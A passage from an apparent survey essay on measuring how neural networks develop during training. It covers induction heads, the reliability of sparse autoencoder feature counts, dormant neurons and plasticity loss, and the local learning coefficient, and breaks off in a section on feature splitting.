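*Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) partly removes this limitation with the Fourier fraction, the share of the variation in the hidden activations that depends only on the sum a + b. A neuron that responds identically to all pairs with the same sum, such as 3 + 4 and 2 + 5, has a fraction of 1. Computing the fraction requires knowing the task, but not which frequencies the network will use.

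They tested it in 20 runs on addition modulo 31, over a stretch of training they had chosen in advance. During that stretch, the training loss varied by less than 8% and the networks kept answering every training pair correctly, but the Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 and accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. These networks used an update rule with steps of fixed length, which keeps the weights moving even when the loss is flat, so ordinary training may behave differently.

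Another of their results counts against the circuit view. At each point in training, they fitted a new readout to the hidden activations, using only the training pairs. This readout reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 updates before the network's own readout did. Fitting it required no knowledge of the trigonometric algorithm, so understanding the mechanism is not the only way to get early warning of generalization.

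### Induction heads and the bump in the loss

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, looked for a similar link between a circuit and a sudden change in language models. Their circuit consists of attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, each of which selects earlier tokens and copies information from them. It works in two steps:

1. A head in an earlier layer records at every position which token came just before.
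2. An induction head in a later layer looks for a position where that record matches the current token. It then raises the probability of the token at that position.

If "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley" earlier in a text, the circuit predicts "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. This usually helps, but in the opening of *Harry Potter* it made the model worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

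Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to predict better, as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. This difference stayed below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. By 5 billion tokens it was about 0.4, and it stayed there in models of many sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a bump. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

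Two interventions support a causal link between induction heads and in-context learning. In one, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that when a head matches against a token, it can also use information from the token before, which builds in the first step of induction. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. In the other, they removed induction heads from small trained attention-only models, and almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such ablations for their large models, and described the evidence there as correlational. They also suggested that models might be learning to combine layers in general at this point in training, which would help other mechanisms as well as induction heads.

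Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) later narrowed the claim in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained two models with a billion weights each. For one, they left out the loss on every token that an induction head could have predicted, about 32% of the total. That model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences and showed no sudden change during training. Leaving out the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens barely affected copying, so the drop in accuracy came from which tokens were left out rather than how many.

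Yet the model still learned tasks such as continuing "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt" with "Cairo", which is not in the prompt. It averaged 19.5% accuracy on 34 tasks of this kind, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the correct answer, it did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Both models acquired these abilities at about the same time. Şahin and colleagues conclude that the 2022 score mostly measures copying. The sudden change was not necessary for this kind of learning, although their main results come from one seed per condition and a few weak induction heads survived.

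Other heads seem to matter more for such tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that function-vector heads, which trigger the task that the examples demonstrate, contribute more to performance than induction heads do. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for learning from a few examples. But in two of its three models, removing induction heads harmed predictions late in a long text more than removing function-vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues had identified a real mechanism and correctly linked it to their score, but the score measured less of in-context learning than they had hoped.

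### From explanation to forecast

An abrupt change in behaviour can come from gradual changes inside the network. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) divides the induction circuit into five computations, groups them into three subcircuits, and attributes the sudden drop in loss to interactions among the subcircuits. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training examples that contribute most to induction heads are evenly distributed over training, with no surge before the abrupt change. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the examples in the period when the heads normally emerge.

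This is why a measure based on a mechanism can change before behaviour does. Barez and colleagues describe another case in which language models developed attention to grammatical relations before they improved on a grammar test, and suppressing that attention delayed the improvement. But they also point out that almost all such evidence is retrospective, because researchers identify the mechanism in the finished model and then look for it in earlier checkpoints.

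Once someone has identified a mechanism, forecasting it in new models becomes possible. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two settings predict when induction heads form:

number of updates ≈ 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of text sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. With B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Raising B to 128 reduces the updates to about 1,300 but increases the tokens to 170 million. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion weights.

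The training data determine whether induction heads form at all. Aoyama and colleagues varied how often a token recurs after appearing in a pair, and how reliably the same token then follows it. When 10% of tokens were such recurrences, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time. When 30% of tokens were recurrences and the same token followed 10% of the time, heads did not form, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs. These results make induction heads unusually predictable, but the formula was fitted to observed runs and does not follow from the mechanism. It also depends on an existing test for induction heads.

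Induction heads also show that features can form at a different time from the circuit they are associated with. Olsson and colleagues identified a period in which induction heads form that ends by 5 billion tokens. In the Pythia models, which train on about 2.1 million tokens per step, that period would end by about step 2,400. Ge and colleagues placed most of their induction features between steps 10,000 and 100,000. These findings need not conflict, since features for repeated text may continue to form long after the heads exist. But using the arrival of those features to date the circuit would probably give a date that is far too late.

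### Cost and coverage

However, each of these explanations took a great deal of work and covers one mechanism. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge the manual effort and note that their measures apply only to small networks on a task that a single circuit can solve. Large-scale pretraining differs in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and Barez and colleagues report that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking carry over to it.

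Newer tools automate part of the work. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input. They used its 30 million features to graph which features influence which others on a given prompt. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call their published examples a biased sample and say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

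*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that also process images, but it still analyses one prompt at a time and relies on human experts to derive the final circuit from the graph.

The doubts about dictionaries also apply to this kind of circuit tracing. The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses and test them by intervening on the original model. Those tests can miss components that matter. If two attention heads do similar work, removing one may have little effect, and some groups of features show an effect only when researchers remove them together.

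It is also unclear how representative the known circuits are. The evidence is strongest for induction heads, which formed in every model with more than one layer that Olsson and colleagues studied. But the later experiments showed that a circuit can be present in every model and still explain less of an ability than when it forms would suggest. No comparable survey exists for most other circuits, and the prompts that researchers manage to trace may be the easier ones.

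Supporters of the circuit view can reply that monitoring a training run requires only knowing the circuits behind the few abilities that matter most, not a complete map. This is reasonable for abilities that someone has already traced in an earlier model, but it doesn't protect against faults that nobody has thought to look for.

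## The case that feature counts describe the dictionary more than the model

A dictionary covers a whole layer, including mechanisms that nobody has thought to trace, but it does not come with the model. Researchers produce it in a second training run with its own width, sparsity level, data, seed and budget. Supporters of the dictionary view argue that most feature counts reflect these choices. Their argument has four steps:

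1. Many different dictionaries reconstruct the same activations about equally well.
2. Feature counts differ between these dictionaries.
3. The usual quality scores cannot identify the dictionary that matches the model's underlying features.
4. Researchers therefore cannot treat a count from one dictionary as a property of the model without further evidence.

Supporters of the population view partly accept that many dictionaries fit equally well. He et al. state that the decomposition their crosscoder finds is not unique. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 paper, concludes that even dictionaries that function similarly may contain different features.

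Feature counts depend on definitions as well as on settings such as width. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a dictionary in which 99.3% of features were active at least once in a million tokens, so almost none were dead by that definition. But 75.4% were active less than a tenth as often as they would be if all features were used equally.

### Noise and bias

The argument can support the claim that the statistics are noisy, that they are biased, or that they measure nothing about training. Averaging over more runs reduces noise, which scatters repeated measurements, but not bias, which shifts them in a consistent direction. If the statistics measure nothing about training, an untrained network would give the same values.

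Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the noise in SAEBench, the standard set of quality tests for sparse autoencoders, by running each test five times on the same dictionary with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.2% of the mean for the most stable scores, but 23% for a score that averaged 0.094. For that score, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least 0.083, which is almost as large as the average score.

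Chanin also trained four variants of a dictionary from three seeds each, and only 7 of 34 scores clearly separated the variants from the noise. More seeds would help with that, but not with two other tests, whose scores at some settings fell as the dictionary trained, as if an untrained dictionary were better. Researchers use these quality scores, which are not feature counts themselves, to decide which dictionary's features to count.

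The best evidence of bias comes from artificial data with known underlying features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built 100-dimensional activations, each the sum of about 20 directions from a list of 3,200. They gave four kinds of sparse autoencoder the correct width and sparsity level. When some directions occurred much more often than others, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. An existing feature that became more common during training could therefore look new.

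Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derive a related bias mathematically. In their example, three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the second and third point in opposite directions along the same axis, so the activation is (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8), or (0.5, 0.2). The best autoencoder recovers strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0, which omits the third feature and makes the second seem weaker than the first. Cui and colleagues prove that recovery becomes exact when features are so rare that they almost never occur together. The size of the error therefore depends on which features co-occur, and that may change during training.

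### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the random-weight control that bears on the strongest claim. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a model with every weight redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of the trained weight matrix it belongs to;
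- the same, except that the input embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) and the readout keep their trained values;
- a noise control, which keeps the trained weights but gives every token a fresh random vector each time it occurs, so that two occurrences of a word have nothing in common.

The TopK dictionaries were fitted to the residual stream with k = 32, and each had 64 times as many features as the activations have dimensions. For each of 100 features sampled from each dictionary, a language model wrote an explanation based on passages where the feature was active. The model then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages activated the feature. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

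In the largest model, the scores of the trained and the three untrained versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the untrained versions scored lower than the trained one. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

Reconstruction quality, measured by explained variance and by the cosine between activation and reconstruction, was also broadly similar for trained and untrained networks, and often far lower for the noise control. The networks with redrawn weights resembled the trained model more than the step-0 network did, perhaps because their weights had the same scale as the trained ones. The results held across several widths, at two sparsity levels, and when the dictionaries were trained on ten times as much text. Another common test measures how well the model still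 predicts text when the reconstruction replaces the activation, but it is meaningless here because an untrained network predicts badly either way.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the trained and untrained networks, the entropy of each feature's activity over different tokens. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. The average rose with depth in trained models, but in the untrained versions it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The untrained versions' features mostly responded to single words, such as "trainers" or "papers", whereas one in the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Only the trained model had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate explanations.

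This control strongly supports the step about quality scores, since a good average score does not show that training produced the features. But it does not support the claim that population statistics measure nothing about training, because Heap and colleagues did not compare shares of dead features or firing frequencies, and the measure that worked, average entropy by layer, is itself a population statistic.

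### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tried the reverse, keeping the trained model and making part of the dictionary random. They fitted dictionaries of 73,728 features to a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. One baseline fixed the decoder at random directions, and another fixed a random encoder. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, let each direction move as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting direction stayed at or above 0.8.

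The table gives results for BatchTopK dictionaries with about 160 active features per token. These dictionaries keep only the strongest feature values across a batch of tokens. Probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as a text's language, where guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures how well changing feature values alters one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

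| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen dictionary also scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained dictionaries, and that current tests cannot show that a dictionary has found meaningful features.

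No single baseline equals the fully trained dictionary on every measure, so it is too strong to say that the baselines match it. Across three layers and two kinds of dictionary, full training was significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point equals 0.8 times the starting vector plus 0.6 times some perpendicular unit vector. It can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any underlying feature, whereas unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.1. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduces the reachable cosine to about 0.3, yet causal editing still scored 0.68. The tests depend only weakly on the exact directions, but even the fully random decoder is paired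 with an encoder that learned from real activations.

### Structure that needs no training

One reply to the random-weight control is that untrained networks pass on structure already in the text. Suppose an input vector is x = Dz, where z lists the strengths of a few concepts and the columns of D are their directions. A layer that multiplies x by a random matrix W produces Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but keeps the same sparse list z, so dictionary learning can still recover it.

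Heap and colleagues found support for this in small random networks with a nonlinearity. But the networks also produced fairly sparse outputs from dense random inputs, so some of the structure may come from the architecture. Heap and colleagues leave open whether the text or the architecture matters more. Either explanation supports the dictionary, but not the use of its feature count as evidence of training, because features inherited from the text or the architecture don't show what the model learned.

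Some statistics, such as token entropy, do separate trained from untrained networks. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess models in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features directly in the coordinates of three language models, without a dictionary. The trained models scored 0.76 to 0.84, compared with 0.60 to 0.68 for untrained copies.

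The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues include step 0, which provides a partial control for the many new features that appear near step 1,000. Inherited structure can explain the features present at initialisation but not those that emerge later.

### Whether a fixed dictionary measures change fairly

Supporters of the population view can also accept the bias and argue that it cancels out when checkpoints are compared. A scale that always reads 2 kg too high still measures weight gain correctly. If width, sparsity level and data stay the same, a change in the count should come from the model. This argument holds only if the error is the same at every checkpoint.

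Some evidence suggests that crosscoders fit different checkpoints about equally well. The crosscoders of Ge and colleagues reconstructed activations at each checkpoint about as well as separate autoencoders did. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applied one crosscoder to four versions of a language model from different stages of later training, and the crosscoder explained between 75.5% and 76.0% of the variance in each. But those versions probably differ much less than the first and last checkpoints of pretraining do. Reconstructing two checkpoints equally well is also weak evidence that a crosscoder recovers their features equally well, since the autoencoders on artificial data explained the same variance while recovering anywhere from 7% to 43% of the directions.

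Differences in activation size are one possible cause of an uneven fit. Crosscoders minimise squared error summed or averaged over checkpoints, as in *Crosscoding Through Time*, so checkpoints with larger activations can count for more. If activations double in length and the relative error stays at 10%, the squared error quadruples, and reducing it lowers the loss more. He et al. avoid this by centring and scaling the data from each checkpoint.

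The sparsity penalty can also hide weak features. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared Gemma-2-2B before and after it was trained as a chatbot. In a crosscoder with an L1 penalty, 3,176 features appeared to be present only in the chatbot, but most failed a closer check. In some cases the penalty had shrunk the feature's decoder vector for the original model to zero, although the feature was present there. In others, different features already represented the same content.

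The same shrinkage would distort a feature's history. If a feature has the value 1, the L1 penalty shortens its decoder vector by λ/2 at each checkpoint, or to zero if its true contribution is shorter than that. With λ = 0.2, the decoder vector stays at zero until the contribution's length exceeds 0.1. A feature that eventually reaches 0.3 would be missing for the first third of its growth, so its gradual formation would seem to start later than it did. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that spares strong features, but it would still shrink features that are just forming, because they are weak.

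The choice of checkpoints is also a setting, and it strongly affected the share of features that He and colleagues found fading early. Holding the settings fixed makes a large shift more credible, but exact dates and shares still depend on the dictionary.

### Controls for a feature statistic

Most of the necessary checks already exist. Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoLens*, used crosscoders to compare parliamentary language across countries and historical periods, and several of their controls would also work for checkpoints. Before researchers treat a feature statistic as a fact about training, they should:

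- Refit the dictionary from several seeds and compare any difference with the spread between them. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* uses 13 seeds for each setting.
- Vary the width, sparsity level, training data, choice of checkpoints and any cut-off in the definition. Bhatia and colleagues call a feature specific to one period if its decoder norm there is at least four times the next largest, and repeat the count with ratios of two, three, six and eight.
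- Repeat the measurement on an untrained network, preferably both at step 0 and with random weights of the trained scale.
- Compare the result with dictionaries that have a random encoder or decoder, trained on the same data.
- Put activations from all checkpoints on the same scale and report the fit for each one separately. Bhatia and colleagues draw no conclusions about features from a crosscoder that leaves more than half the variance unexplained.
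- Test whether an apparently new feature was really absent before. Minder and colleagues do this by finding the multiple of the feature's contribution that best fits the other model's activations. A multiple near zero, relative to the one for the model that has the feature, means that it was absent.
- Train a second crosscoder on data with the checkpoint labels shuffled, which should contain no real change. Bhatia and colleagues require the real crosscoder to find at least twice as many specific features as the shuffled one. If it does not, they treat the comparison as unsupported, and do not conclude that nothing changed.

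## The case for aggregate measurements that need no dictionary

Most of these controls guard against errors that the dictionary introduces. Supporters of dictionary-free measurements agree that measuring a whole network can reveal faults in training, but they point out that the best-established examples count neurons or measure the shape of the loss. Neurons are part of the model, so everyone who studies a checkpoint starts from the same list. They also keep their places in the network throughout training, so researchers don't have to match units between checkpoints.

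### Dormant neurons in reinforcement learning

The clearest example comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly studied DQN, an agent that plays Atari games. Its network estimates how much future reward each possible action will bring. They gave each neuron i a score that compares its activity with the rest of its layer:

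sᵢ = (average of |hᵢ| over a sample of inputs) / (mean of these averages over all neurons in the layer)

Here hᵢ is the neuron's activation, and a neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose a layer has four neurons with average absolute activations of 4, 3, 0.9 and 0.1. The layer mean is 2, so the scores are 2, 1.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The last neuron is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025. Each score is relative to the layer mean, so the scores do not change if all the activations in the layer shrink by the same factor.

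The share of dormant neurons rose steadily as DQN trained, even at the strictest threshold, τ = 0. The main cause seems to be that the network's training targets keep changing as it learns, because DQN adjusts its estimate for one moment towards the reward it received plus its own estimate for the next moment. Sokar and colleagues tested this on image classification. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell during training. When they periodically reshuffled the labels, the number rose, with a jump at each reshuffle. Agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games also accumulated dormant neurons, but not when the targets were fixed too.

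Dormant neurons rarely recovered, and deleting them during training did not affect the agent's performance. But they limit what the network can still learn. A trained network with many dormant neurons was worse at learning to imitate a stronger agent than a freshly initialised network was. The two networks also differ in ways other than dormancy, so this comparison does not isolate its effect. Better evidence comes from a remedy called ReDo.

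ReDo periodically finds the dormant neurons, gives them new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. A recycled neuron therefore has no immediate effect on the output, but it can become useful through training. Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 Atari games with different numbers of weight updates per step of play. More updates, which should help an agent learn more from the same experience, produced more dormant neurons and made the ordinary agent's performance collapse. With ReDo, performance improved instead. At one update per step, four times the usual rate, ReDo also did better than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole layer.

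Recycling random neurons or the most active ones made performance collapse, so the benefit depended on choosing neurons with low scores, which didn't require knowing what any neuron represented.

### Loss of plasticity

Dormancy is one symptom of a wider problem, loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn new things. This differs from forgetting what it learned before. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long sequence of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear network, and sometimes worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

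In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues introduced 100 image classes five at a time and compared the network at each stage with one trained from scratch on the same classes. The incrementally trained network did better at first, but it fell behind after 40 classes and ended 5% less accurate. Meanwhile, the share of its units active less than 1% of the time rose rapidly, and its stable rank fell. Stable rank measures how varied a layer's activity is. To calculate it, they split the activity into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value for its strength, and count how many of the largest values are needed to exceed 99% of the total. A layer of four units with singular values of 60, 39.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has a stable rank of 2.

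The same pattern appeared in a simulated ant that learned to walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, although the floor and the task never changed. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode, and most of the network's units had become dormant.

Dohare and colleagues' continual backpropagation also recycles units, but chooses them by a different score. The score is a unit's activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, so a very active unit can still score low if those weights are small. In a layer of 512 units, the method replaced about one unit every 200 updates, and this eliminated the loss of plasticity in the 100-class experiment. Penalising large weights, without recycling units, also preserved plasticity in the sequence of two-class tasks.

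### Corrections to the dormancy score

Later work has confirmed that networks lose plasticity, but has cast doubt on activity as the way to detect it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, a paper that shares an author with the original dormancy study, identify three problems in newer networks:

- Where several branches of a network merge, the activation after the merge does not show what a neuron in one branch contributed.
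- With some alternatives to ReLU, a neuron can have an output near zero and still learn.
- Normalisation layers rescale activations, so a neuron's value no longer reflects only its own behaviour.

In BRO-net, an agent with merged branches and normalisation, ReDo missed many neurons that had stopped learning and reset others that were still learning well. Liu and colleagues' replacement, GraMa, keeps the form of ReDo's score but uses the size of the loss gradient at the neuron instead of the size of its activation, so it measures how strongly training is still changing the neuron. Resetting neurons by this score worked as well as ReDo in simple networks and better in newer ones.

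This correction matters for language models because most of them have residual connections, normalisation and activation functions other than ReLU. A count of quiet neurons is therefore weaker evidence of a fault in these models than in the Atari agents. *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the count depends on the choice of inputs and threshold, as a count of dead features does.

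The effect of network size also varies by setting. Sokar and colleagues found similar shares of dormant neurons when they doubled and quadrupled the width of DQN's layers. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in another family of agents, large dense networks developed more dormant neurons and shrinking gradients late in training, while large networks with most connections removed did not. Dormancy is only one of several possible causes. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two others: a gradual decline in the effective learning rate and outdated statistics in the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates.

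Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for plasticity loss in language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding token embeddings. They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle. After every cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its loss fell.

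All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The two smallest got worse right after the first cycle, whereas a model with 83 million weights began to decline only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens. The largest first improved by more than 1.5%, as knowledge of other languages helped it, and then declined. The delay grew with model size, but less than proportionally. Models trained on a constant mixture of languages also declined, so the decline does not require abrupt changes in the data.

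Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer at the start of each language, so outdated optimizer statistics cannot explain the fault. They also measured dormant units, weight growth and inactive attention heads, but found no conclusive evidence of a cause. The evidence for the fault in language models therefore comes from the test on Vietnamese, and no neuron count has yet been shown to replace that test.

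### The local learning coefficient

The second kind of dictionary-free measurement examines the loss surface, which gives the loss for every possible setting of the weights. The surface is degenerate around a given setting if the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks,

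V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a second geometric quantity, equal to 1 in simple cases. For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is within ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The volume is then 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, the volume is 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss at all adds nothing to λ. A lower LLC therefore means a more degenerate surface, and a rising LLC means that the loss depends more precisely on the weights.

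Nobody can compute this volume directly for a neural network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate the LLC by sampling weights near a checkpoint, with a pull towards low loss and another back to the starting point:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint)

The number of examples n and the factor β set how strongly the sampler favours low loss. With nβ = 30 and an average loss 0.5 above the checkpoint's, the estimate is 30 × 0.5 = 15. If the loss surface is more degenerate, the sampler finds low-loss weights more easily and the estimate is lower.

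Hoogland and colleagues applied this to a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million weights. They treated plateaus in the LLC curve as boundaries between stages of training, and found five stages. They separately measured the model's predictions and attention heads to find out what happened in each stage. In the first stage the model learned bigrams, which fits the early statistical phase that Ge and colleagues describe. In the second it learned longer common sequences. Heads that record the previous token began to form in the third stage, and induction heads in the fourth.

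Similar stages appeared with other random seeds. In a second transformer, trained on a regression task, the LLC also revealed stage boundaries that ordinary measures of the surface's curvature did not. It is impressive that a single number, computed without any information about induction heads, located the period in which they formed. The progress measures for modular addition required researchers to specify the circuit in advance.

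The LLC needs no dictionary, but it has other limitations. The theory defines it at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. The results also depend on settings. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates only with a strong enough pull towards the starting point, and locating the plateaus requires smoothing the curve and choosing a threshold.

Finding a boundary between stages also doesn't show what changed in the model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) notes that the main developmental changes in the fifth stage are still unknown, and *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes that stage simply as convergence. The second paper narrows the measure to single attention heads, again in two-layer models. Hoogland and colleagues expect changes in larger models to be more gradual, which could make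 the plateaus harder to find.

Other dictionary-free measurements have been applied to larger models. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracks the internal state of Pythia-1.4B from layer to layer at all 154 published checkpoints. The model enters a region of the diagram that the paper calls the working phase during training, and the eight trained models in the study all fall there. The 156 untrained runs end up in regions of collapse or noise, depending on the scale of their initial weights. The statistic therefore separates trained models from random-weight controls in this study, but entering the working phase does not identify any particular ability.

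### Neurons as the units to count

If most neurons had an understandable function, researchers could have both a fixed list of units and a description of each. Several papers from 2026 argue that this is achievable. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Shone and Dunlap report that what a neuron writes to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would make neurons in different layers easier to compare.

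Cammarata also followed individual neurons through training. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and argues that it explains most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs. So even though a fixed list of neurons makes each one easy to find again, its old description may no longer apply. The same can happen to features inherited from one checkpoint's dictionary to the next.

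Some useful neuron counts don't require describing what the neurons represent. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a large Qwen model to zero on each token, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep to hold the loss to the same rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Explaining one of the largest model's predictions therefore means considering about twenty times as many neurons.

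Even here, the counting rule affects the result. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks and one shared block processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left the shared block untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the original rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, but ranking all the neurons together showed that only 12% were needed. In two other models of this type, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective.

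### Counts without labels

The main objection to the dictionary-free view is that counting neurons doesn't reveal what they represent unless someone interprets them. This hardly matters for some faults, since ReDo restored learning without any labels. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, likewise compare every neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the original, which shows where the model changed before anyone interprets how. But researchers still have to work out what the neurons do to learn which ability is emerging or what a hidden behaviour is.

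Labels are available, but producing them takes additional tools. Tigges and colleagues used AI research agents to run experiments on neurons and describe them. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. But descriptions based only on what activates a neuron can miss its function. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but its automated description did not mention John.

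The estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main job also depends on judgement. Cammarata notes that it varies with how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internal processes that anyone understands at below 0.01%. Hilton's figure need not contradict Cammarata's, because one could know the main job of each neuron and still not understand how millions of them work together.

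In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the increase in that share cannot be attributed to the models alone. To compare the share of understandable neurons across checkpoints, researchers would have to keep the labelling method fixed, just as they have to fix the dictionary's settings when they count features.

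## Whether feature splitting measures the model or the dictionary's width

A dictionary's width affects its feature count more directly than any other setting. A wider dictionary usually contains narrower features, so one feature for a topic becomes several. If this continues without limit, a model has no definite number of features. A growing count could then mean that training added detail to the model, or only that the dictionary had room to divide what the model already represented.

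### From 512 features to 34 million

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in their one-layer transformer. The smallest dictionary, with 512 features, had one feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three. One responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for. A dictionary of 16,384 features had many more base64 features.

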